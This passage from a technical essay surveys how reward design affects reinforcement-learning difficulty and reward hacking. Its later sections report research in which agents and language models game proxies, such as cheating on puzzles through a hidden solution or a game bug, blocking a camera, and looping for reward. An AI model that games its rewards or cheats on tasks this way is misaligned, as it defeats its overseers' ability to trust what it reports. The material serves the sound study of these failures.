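If the agent received all of the second reward at the end of the run, the effective horizon would stay the same, because GORP uses only the total reward for each run. This is consistent with the earlier symbol-copying task, where agents learned equally well when all the reward came at the end.

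Laidlaw and colleagues used the effective horizon and several older measures to predict how many steps an algorithm needs. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of steps across the environments that each algorithm solved.

| Prediction from | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions and length of run | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Number of states and actions and length of run | 0.26 | 0.31 |
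| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The other algorithm's actual number | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective planning window is the number of steps the agent has to look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. The effective horizon was a better predictor, and it predicted the results of each algorithm, PPO and DQN, about as well as the other's results did. Half of its predictions were within a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, whereas the worst-case formula in the first row was typically wrong by a factor of over ten billion. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for instance, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵.

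The main practical drawback of the effective horizon is that calculating it requires a complete table of the environment, which is rarely available for tasks people want to solve.

### Changing only the reward

Comparing environments mixes the effects of rewards and dynamics, so a better test for our purposes is to change only the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and compared the predicted change in the number of steps with the actual change.

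| Prediction from | Correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 times | 0.35 | 12 times |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 times | 0.70 | 12 times |
| Measures that ignore the reward | 0 | 1.3 times | 0 | 1.9 times |

They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, but these results are much weaker than those for different environments. The planning window did better for DQN. Measures that ignore the reward (last row) always predict no change, yet their typical error was the smallest. Shaping therefore made little difference in most of these grid worlds, and the effective horizon tended to predict larger changes than happened.

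In theory, the effective horizon may also miss some of the benefits of shaping. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, shaping changes all of GORP's averages in a given state by the same amount, so the effective horizon stays the same. Any predicted change must come from runs that end where the potential isn't zero, or from approximations in the calculation. But PPO and DQN also learn from estimates they make partway through a run, and shaping can improve those estimates.

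### Random dynamics and images

GORP relies on returning to exactly the same state, which is often impossible when the dynamics are random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore define a stochastic version:

H = the lowest value of k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best in any state. These are the values for an agent that plans the first k steps optimally and acts at random after that. Returns range from 0 to 1. With two actions, k = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the stochastic effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 100 ≈ 7.6.

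"The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments" made the BRIDGE environments random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the agent repeats its previous action. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy earned at least 95% of the optimal return. The paper replaced GORP with SQIRL, which explores at random in the same way but uses a neural network to estimate values for states it has not seen. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. Among environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48.

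This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's. It's less direct evidence for the effective horizon as a measure, because these comparisons use SQIRL's performance rather than the value of H. The researchers also tuned k and m separately for each environment.

What the agent observes also matters. Conserva and colleagues trained DQN on variants of two kinds of grid world and of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout. The agent saw either an image or a list of numbers describing the same state. They fitted a linear model to predict the return lost during training from the effective horizon, the suboptimality gaps, the diameter, the type of environment and the type of observation. It explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models for each type of observation explained 60% for lists of numbers and 30% for images.

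DQN did worse with image observations in the simple grid worlds but better with them in Freeway and Breakout. Separate models for the four types of environment explained between 42% and 96% of the variation, but the useful predictors differed between them. In Freeway, only the type of observation was significant.

These results look much worse for the effective horizon than those from BRIDGE, likely in part because the two teams predicted different things. Laidlaw and colleagues ranked environments by the time an algorithm took to find an optimal policy, and left out those it never solved. Conserva and colleagues predicted the total loss during training, in only four types of environment and with two kinds of observation. A measure can separate easy games from very hard ones and still fail to capture the effect of a different kind of observation.

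### Simple rewards with complex values

Agents like DQN have to learn a value function, which gives the optimal return from each state or after each action. A simple reward function can have a very complex value function. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) shows this using circuit complexity, the number of logic gates a circuit needs to compute a function. The paper allows only a fixed number of layers of gates, so its measure, unlike description length, also limits the number of sequential steps in a computation.

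The simplest example amounts to a row of n lights. At each step the agent chooses two lights and switches both. It receives a reward of 1 whenever all the lights are off. A small circuit can compute this reward, because it only has to check that every light is off. The dynamics are simple too, since a light changes only if the agent chooses it.

If 1 stands for a light that is on, the agent can get from 1001 to 0000 in one move but can never get there from 1011. Each move changes the number of lights that are on by two or not at all, so an odd number stays odd. The optimal return is therefore above zero only if the number of lights that are on is even. Any circuit for the value function has to compute whether this number is even, and with a fixed number of layers, the number of gates required grows exponentially with n.

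The same reward would have a simple value function if one action switched off all the lights. The result also depends on the limit on the number of layers, because a circuit whose depth grows with n can go through the lights one by one using few gates.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family of tasks, in which the agent has to match a target pattern of lights. A pointer indicates one light at a time, and the agent either switches that light or moves the pointer to the next one. The gap between reward and value remains for any target pattern, and usually even when the switch works only under a randomly chosen condition.

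Feng and Zhong (2024), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this gap may mean little for deep learning, because small neural networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions in the broader family. In one of the harder tasks they construct, the state contains a logical formula with n variables. The agent first chooses whether to give up, which eventually earns 0.5, or to try to make the formula true by setting the variables one at a time, which earns 1 if it succeeds. Checking whether the finished assignment makes the formula true is easy, but to make the right first choice, the agent has to know whether any assignment does. This problem is NP-complete and has no known efficient general solution, so both the optimal policy and the value function are hard to compute.

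In another task, the state contains a logic circuit. The agent works out the output of one gate at a time and gets a reward of 1 if the final output is 1. A good policy is easy to represent because it just chooses a gate whose inputs are already known. The value function is harder to represent because predicting the return requires working out the output of the whole circuit. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, neural networks with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units can't represent it. In these examples, the reward and dynamics are the easiest to represent and the value function is the hardest, with the policy in between.

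Both teams also tested simulated robots. Zhu and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce the reward, the dynamics and the values for five robots, and the networks' error was always largest on the values. But the values were a trained agent's own estimates, so part of their complexity may come from the agent's mistakes. The pattern also does not always hold. Feng and Zhong point out that a reward of zero everywhere gives a value function of zero, however complex the dynamics are.

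A simple reward is therefore most helpful to an agent that learns the reward and dynamics and then plans. Such an agent may need less data, but the planning is still difficult. Shaping with the optimal return moves the difficulty from planning to the reward. In the task with the lights, the agent could then choose well by looking only at the next reward, but computing that reward would require checking whether the number of lights is even.

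### Measures based on random policies

Researchers can estimate difficulty with less computation by trying many policies without training any of them. *Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring difficulty by the share of deterministic policies whose expected return from the starting state is no higher than a chosen threshold. If this share is b, an algorithm that tries policies at random needs 1/(1 − b) attempts on average to find one that exceeds the threshold.

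In both 20-step corridors, a deterministic policy reaches the goal only if it moves right in all 20 states before the goal. If it moves left in any of them, it repeats that mistake forever. With a threshold of zero, the bad-policy density is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰ in both corridors, so it can't explain why random moves succeed 5,000 times sooner in the first. An agent that moves randomly can recover from a wrong move because it chooses a new action at every step.

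Another limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that shaping may make a reward far easier to learn from without changing its bad-policy density. The paper also proves that computing the exact density is NP-hard. Estimates from samples are least useful when the density is close to 0 or 1. In the corridor, for example, an estimate from 1,000 random policies would almost certainly be exactly 1.

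For large tasks, *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) samples untrained neural networks instead of tables. Plots of their returns show how often a random network does well and how consistently each one performs.

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned such samples into the two measures that Nkhumise and colleagues later tested. The first is

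policy information capacity = H(R) − average of H(R | θ)

where H now stands for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, R is the return and θ is a network's weights. The value is high when different networks get different returns but each network gets nearly the same return every time. It is then easy to tell which of two networks is better after a few runs.

Policy-optimal information capacity replaces the return with a variable that is 1 if the run was optimal and 0 if not. A run with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return. The temperature η sets how quickly this probability falls as r drops below r_max, and Furuta and colleagues choose the value that makes the measure as large as possible. On standard control tasks, both measures correlated better with the scores of trained agents than several alternatives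 did.

The robot-arm experiment shows where the measures fail. Nkhumise and colleagues tested 10,000 random networks for 500 runs each on three arms. The table lists the arms from easiest to hardest, with all values multiplied by 1,000. Higher values should mean easier tasks.

| Arm | Policy information, dense | Policy information, sparse | Policy-optimal, dense | Policy-optimal, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
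| One link, 1.00 m | 4,005 | 85.1 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4,153 | 71.2 | 4.11 | 1.20 |
| Two links, 1.65 m in total | 4,200 | 46.0 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Training agents with an algorithm called SAC confirmed the true order of difficulty. With the sparse reward, SAC couldn't learn to control the two-link arm at all without a technique for learning from failed attempts.

Both measures rank the arms correctly with the sparse reward. With the dense reward, policy information capacity ranks them in exactly the reverse order. It counts all variation in returns, including variation between bad policies and worse ones, which may contribute to the error. A reward function and its negative always have the same policy information capacity, even if almost every policy is good under one and almost none is under the other. Policy-optimal information capacity gives more weight to high returns, but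 with the dense reward it ranks the longer one-link arm as easier than the shorter one.

The plots from random weight guessing were more reliable. In them, the two-link arm correctly appeared harder than the one-link arms, and the sparse reward harder than the dense one. However, the plots didn't distinguish between the two one-link arms, and they don't give a number for difficulty. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation at intervals during training, with random changes to the agent's current weights. This would cover policies the agent is likely to reach, but the result would depend on the learning algorithm.

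### Reward variance in language-model training

Language models don't start reinforcement learning from random weights, so it makes more sense to measure how a reward scores the answers they already give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on the scores of a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons of answers. People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a language model learns.

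They focus on reward variance, which is the variance of the scores for the answers that the language model would give to one prompt. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and their scores differ by d. Then

reward variance = p(1 − p)d²

size of the training signal = p(1 − p)d

The training signal here is the rate at which the average score rises as training makes the better answer more likely. This signal and the variance of the scores are both small if the scores are close together or if the model almost never gives one of the answers. Accuracy doesn't take into account the gap between scores or how often the model gives each answer. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but their variance is 2,500 times smaller.

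Multiplying the scores by 50 can fix this example. But a reward model can also give very different scores to answers that the language model never produces, and similar scores to the answers it does produce. Rescaling all the scores to a standard range would not help then.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

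If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. The bound doesn't guarantee that training is fast when the variance is high.

The same quantity can distinguish the two corridors. In runs of 420 random steps, the agent reaches the goal about 63% of the time in the first corridor and 0.02% in the second. If we count reaching the goal as 1 and failing as 0, the variance is 0.23 in the first and 0.0002 in the second. But the variance of whole-run returns can't explain why Shaped is easier to learn from than Sparse, because shaping adds the same amount to every run from a given starting state. This limitation matters less when a language model receives a single score for a complete answer.

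To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on seven rewards, all on the same scale. One was a high-quality reward model that served as the true reward. Five others were trained on its comparisons, each with a different share taken from the language model's own answers. The seventh kept the true reward's ranking but made the scores less distinct.

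| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, less distinct scores | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in the true reward. The reward that kept the true ranking but gave less distinct scores produced much slower progress than less accurate rewards. In the first two passes, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

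Seven rewards is a small sample for a correlation. Among the five learned ones, variance and accuracy on the model's own answers rise together, so their effects can't be separated. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the two perfectly accurate rewards, one of which the researchers designed to have low variance. But the theorem predicts this result, and similar experiments with a smaller language model and a different true reward agreed with it.

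Accuracy matters more in some other uses of a reward model. If a system generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

Reward variance also depends on the language model, so a reward model can be more effective for training some language models than others. Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, and the reward model that most improved the true reward differed between language models. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not lead to a higher true reward.

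## Predicting whether a reward will be gamed

A reward can be easy to learn from and still teach the wrong behaviour. For example, training on RM-Gemma-2B raised the score that model gave but not the true score. Greater complexity could plausibly make gaming more or less likely, since a complicated reward may offer more loopholes but a simple one may leave out something that matters. Progress-only has one term and a one-line description, and an agent can still game it.

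### The loop in the corridor

Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach state 4, so that Sparse is the intended reward and Progress-only is the proxy. Under Progress-only, walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

and nothing afterwards, because the agent can't leave state 4. If the agent instead walks to state 3 and then steps back and forth forever, it collects 1 on every second step:

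1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 2.71 + 0.6561/(1 − 0.81) = 6.16

The loop is the best policy for Progress-only, and it earns nothing under Sparse.

The flaw is that stepping back carries no penalty. Suppose the designer also subtracts 1 for every step back. Each lap of the loop now loses 1 and then gains 1 a step later, when discounting has reduced that gain to 0.9. The loop's return falls to 2.33, while the straight walk still earns 3.44. This repair differs slightly from the shaping term in Shaped. It adds s′ − s instead of 0.9s′ − s, and the extra 0.1s′ slightly rewards being far along the corridor, which here happens to favour the goal.

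Whether the agent loops also depends on its discount factor, γ. In state 3, finishing earns 1 and looping earns γ/(1 − γ²), so looping is better only if γ is above about 0.618. An agent with γ = 0.5 would go straight to the goal under the original Progress-only reward.

### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

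J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the return under one reward and worsens it under the other. Sparse and Progress-only are hackable because they rank the straight walk and the loop in opposite orders.

By the main theorem, if the set contains all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is shortest for policies that can depend on the past. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy. The agent can choose between these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start, and both returns rise steadily as the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy has the same return as the coin-tossing policy at some weight α under R₁ and at some weight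 β under R₂. If α and β differ, the coin-tossing policy with a weight halfway between them does better than the other policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable. If α and β are equal for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Skalse and colleagues describe each policy that depends only on the current state by its discounted visit counts. The return under each of the two reward functions is a weighted sum of these counts. If the set of policies allows small changes to the counts in every direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, unless both returns increase in exactly the same direction. The theorem therefore also covers smaller sets, such as all policies within some margin of the best return, or all policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

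By contrast, for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is a second reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but is neither equivalent to it nor constant on the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in the original statement of this result, which fails when all the policies' visit counts lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the first reward or reverses it.

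The repaired version of Progress-only and Sparse are hackable over stochastic policies but not over deterministic ones. Of the deterministic policies that start in state 0, only the straight walk reaches the goal, and it earns the most under both rewards. All the others earn 0 under Sparse, so no pair of them can conflict. A stochastic policy, however, can leave state 0 with probability 0.1 at each step and then walk straight to the goal. Under the repaired reward, this policy earns 1.81 and the loop earns 2.33, but under Sparse it earns 0.38 and the loop earns 0. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, even though they have the same best policy.

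We can learn little from the proxy alone about whether it will be gamed, as an example from Skalse and colleagues shows. A robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each room has a value to the owner and a reward under the proxy.

| Value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms |
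| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

In this example, leaving out one room is safe, but leaving out two is not. The last two rows have the same proxy, so every measure of its complexity is the same in both, yet only one row is hackable. Similarly, the progress-only reward would be a good one for a designer who just wanted the agent to move around. Gaming depends on both the proxy and the true reward, so a score computed from only one of them can't determine whether gaming will occur.

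Hackability is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable pair of rewards may not lead to gaming in practice, because training may never reach the policies on which the rewards conflict. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, although a high proxy return with a low true return is usually much more worrying than the reverse.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and counts a policy optimised for the proxy as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. Progress-only fails by this definition too, because in the corridor an agent moving at random earns about 0.27 under Sparse, while the loop earns 0. The repaired version passes because its best policy earns 0.729.

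### Rewards that leave something out

The strongest argument that simple rewards invite gaming comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's proxy depends on only some of them. The model assumes that:

- the person's utility increases with every attribute;
- resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them;
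- the proxy increases with every attribute it includes;
- the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little further to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

This might still be an acceptable outcome, so the main theorem adds two conditions. Any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level. The first condition holds, for example, when attributes have diminishing value and a cost that doesn't shrink.

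Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for the other two, for a utility of 18.8. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system then keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until both reach 0, and utility falls to 14.1.

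We can repeat this calculation for other numbers of attributes. The final utility is 10 with one attribute in the proxy, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. More terms are always better here, and only the complete proxy beats the starting point. (The losses stay limited because no attribute has a reason to go below zero in this example. From a poor enough start, even an incomplete proxy would be an improvement.)

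However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that short proxies can work if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, because every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In their method, the person also gives the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. Each proxy has just two attributes, the one that currently yields the most utility for the resources it uses and the one that yields the least. If utility and resource costs are suitably smooth and curved, this process converges to the best possible state. The harm in their main theorem is therefore only partly due to the proxy having few terms. It also depends on leaving the proxy unchanged and failing to protect the attributes it omits. They point out that holding a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is itself a hard problem.

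### Terms that should not be there

The opposite argument is that every added term gives the agent something new to exploit. The bicycle rode in circles because its designers had added a reward for progress. An agent in a boat-racing game likewise went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how small such a term can be. In its main example, the true reward is a large amount M for reaching a terminal goal, and the agent can get there through an instrumental goal, a state useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives M/20 at the instrumental goal, an agent that stays there receives M/20 on every step, which is more than it would average by pursuing the terminal goal. The proxy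 is wrong because it adds a reward for the instrumental goal's usefulness, which already comes from the reward it leads to.

These two arguments are compatible because they concern different terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that everything in the proxy is something the person values, which rules out a progress bonus or any other term for guidance. Their result supports adding missing outcomes, but not hints about how to achieve them, unless the hints take the form of potential shaping. Counting the terms in a written reward doesn't distinguish outcomes from hints, so a rise from three terms to five could make gaming more or less likely. Even adding a missing outcome can do harm if its weight is wrong. In the cleaning example, the robot could still go wrong with all three rooms in the proxy.

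### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on gaming. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The proxies had three types of error. Misweighted proxies keep the intended considerations but change their relative importance. Proxies with an ontological error measure a concept by the wrong quantity or set of quantities, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Proxies with an error of scope measure the right thing over too small an area.

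They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Task | Proxy | Type | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
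| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

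One of the four misweighted proxies led to gaming, compared with three of the four ontological errors. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, and the researchers chose the proxies themselves. But the number of terms doesn't explain the pattern. Replacing commuting time with speed leaves that number unchanged, but it produced the most striking failure. Small networks slowed the traffic slightly to let cars join a highway. Larger ones stopped the joining cars altogether. The average speed stayed high because most cars were already on the highway, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

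The proxy was the same for the small and large networks, so the reward alone could not have predicted which of them would game it. Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the table counts the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as safe, but training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including several where the agents gamed the proxy.

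In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most past examples of reward hacking were benign and that designers could usually correct the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Since the danger depends on the agent's capabilities even when the objective is fixed, it again can't be determined from the objective's complexity.

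### Stopping before the true reward falls

In several of these experiments, the true reward rose before it fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. Each policy's discounted visit counts define a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in the same space. The paper measures the difference between two rewards by the angle between their directions, after removing the part of each that can't affect the ranking of policies. This angle is a STARC metric.

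A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose policies are points (x, y) in a triangle, where x and y can't be negative and add up to at most 1. The true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is 2x + y, so the angle between them is 37°. Training starts at (0, 0) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the sloping side: (2/3, 1/3) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
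| Best point for the proxy: (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Both rewards rise at first. Once training reaches the side of the triangle, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up y to gain x, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy

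In the triangle, the rule's threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The gain per unit of distance is 2.24 on the way to the sloping side and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops training on reaching that side, where the true reward is 1.33. The rule guarantees that no reward within the angle θ of the proxy has started to fall.

They tested this on randomly generated rewards in grid worlds, trees and random environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early gives up real improvements, and the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in a grid world with a cliff. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, so someone must already know roughly how wrong the proxy is. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

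### A direct test of sparsity

Karwowski and colleagues also tested directly whether a complexity measure predicts gaming. They generated random environments, varied one property at a time, and measured how far the true reward had fallen from its peak by the end of optimisation.

| Property | Correlation with the size of the fall | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8% |
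| Sparsity | −0.09 | 1% |
| Discount factor γ | 0.07 | 1% or less |
| Number of states | −0.01 | 0% |

Sparsity predicted almost nothing. Even the direction of its effect is uncertain, because the paper doesn't make clear whether a high value means more zeros or fewer. The rewards were also random numbers with zeros in random places, whereas the zeros in a hand-written reward usually have a purpose. The test didn't cover the number of terms or description length, so it leaves open whether those would predict better.

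The angle was the best predictor in the table, as expected if gaming is a relation between two rewards, but it left 92% of the variation unexplained. This may be because whether the true reward falls also depends on where the sides of the solid lie, which the dynamics determine. If the triangle's sloping side were steep enough, moving along it would raise both rewards. The weak effect of γ is consistent with the corridor example, where only a patient agent prefers the loop.

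### How hard the exploit is to find

How far ahead an agent must plan to game a reward may matter more than the complexity of the reward itself. To game Progress-only, an agent in state 3 has to give up an immediate reward of 1 to collect more later. If it plans only two steps ahead, it finishes, because finishing earns 1 and stepping back and then forward earns only 0.9. If it plans three steps ahead, it steps back, because stepping back and then walking to the goal earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. It makes the same choice each time it returns to state 3, so it never reaches the goal.

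*MONA* (2025) tests this idea by limiting how far ahead an agent optimises. In one environment, the agent can cheat by blocking a camera with boxes, and the experimenters varied whether this took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes the exploit required, the further ahead the agent could optimise without learning to cheat. In practice, designers rarely know how complex the simplest exploit is, so they have to guess cautiously.

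Whether a reward is gamed also depends on how hard the task is to solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models the puzzles Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and 15-Puzzle, each with two planted opportunities to cheat: a hidden copy of the solution and a bug in the game's logic. The experimenters made the puzzles harder by, for example, allowing fewer guesses or adding more disks. The same exploits were available at every level, but for most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination was tested with only ten games, so individual rates are imprecise, but the trend is consistent. A simple rule such as "solve the puzzle" can therefore be safe on easy puzzles but lead to frequent cheating on hard ones.

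*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including gamed rewards, and argues that large pretrained models can make these failures worse.

### Repairing a proxy

If gaming depends on the difference between two rewards, the complexity of that difference may be more useful to know than the complexity of either one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build a method on this idea. They write the true reward as

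R(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

and learn only the correction g, in four steps that they repeat:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Generate runs from this policy and from a reference policy, which may be far from optimal.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g to fit all the answers so far.

The answers alone don't determine g. If the person prefers the run with the lower proxy reward, g could either raise that run's reward or lower the other's. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most gaming comes from rewards that are too high somewhere. It also pushes g towards zero on pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. Both preferences weaken over time, in case the assumptions are wrong.

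In the corridor, lowering rewards takes three corrections, one for each step back from states 1, 2 and 3. Correcting only the step back from state 3 would move the loop to states 1 and 2. Raising rewards takes one correction. If the reward for the step into state 4 is 5 instead of 1, the straight walk is worth 6.36, more than the loop's 6.16. Either way, the corrections change only a few of the ten rows.

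Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tasks from Pan and colleagues. It matched or outperformed methods that learn a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the proxy, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good policies. This suggests that a proxy can be badly gamed and still be mostly right. The size of the correction roughly indicates how much feedback a repair will need, but it doesn't measure danger, since one wrong entry was enough to make the Mirage reward fail. Designers can estimate the size only after someone has started comparing the agent's behaviour with what they wanted.

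## Predicting which goal carries over to new situations

Even a reward that nobody can game may not determine which goal the agent learns. Suppose a flag marks the corridor's goal and the agent can see where it is. If the flag is at the right end in every training run, an agent that heads for the flag and an agent that always goes right behave identically and earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the flag is somewhere else. If the agent starts in the middle, in state 2, and the flag is at the left end, heading for the flag earns 0.9 and going right earns nothing.

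The designer's reward function can't determine whether the agent learns to reach the flag or to reach state 4. A reward of 1 for reaching the flag and a reward of 1 for reaching state 4 are different formulas, but they give the same numbers throughout training. If complexity matters here, the relevant measure has to be how complex each candidate goal is for the learner.

The best-known real case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin (Langosco and colleagues, 2022; Shah and colleagues, 2022). The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, but because the coin was always at the right end in training, it learned to run to the right (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it.

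This could be because agents learn the simpler goal, since running right doesn't require recognising a coin. It could also be because running right was useful at nearly every moment of training, whereas the coin mattered only at the end of a level. Comparing one pair of goals isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Training on the worst case

One remedy is to move the goal in some training runs. Say the agent always starts in the middle and the flag is at the left end in a share q of the runs. Heading for the flag then earns 0.9 on average, and going right earns 0.9(1 − q). With q = 1%, the averages are 0.9 and 0.891, a difference that could easily be too small to affect what the agent learns.

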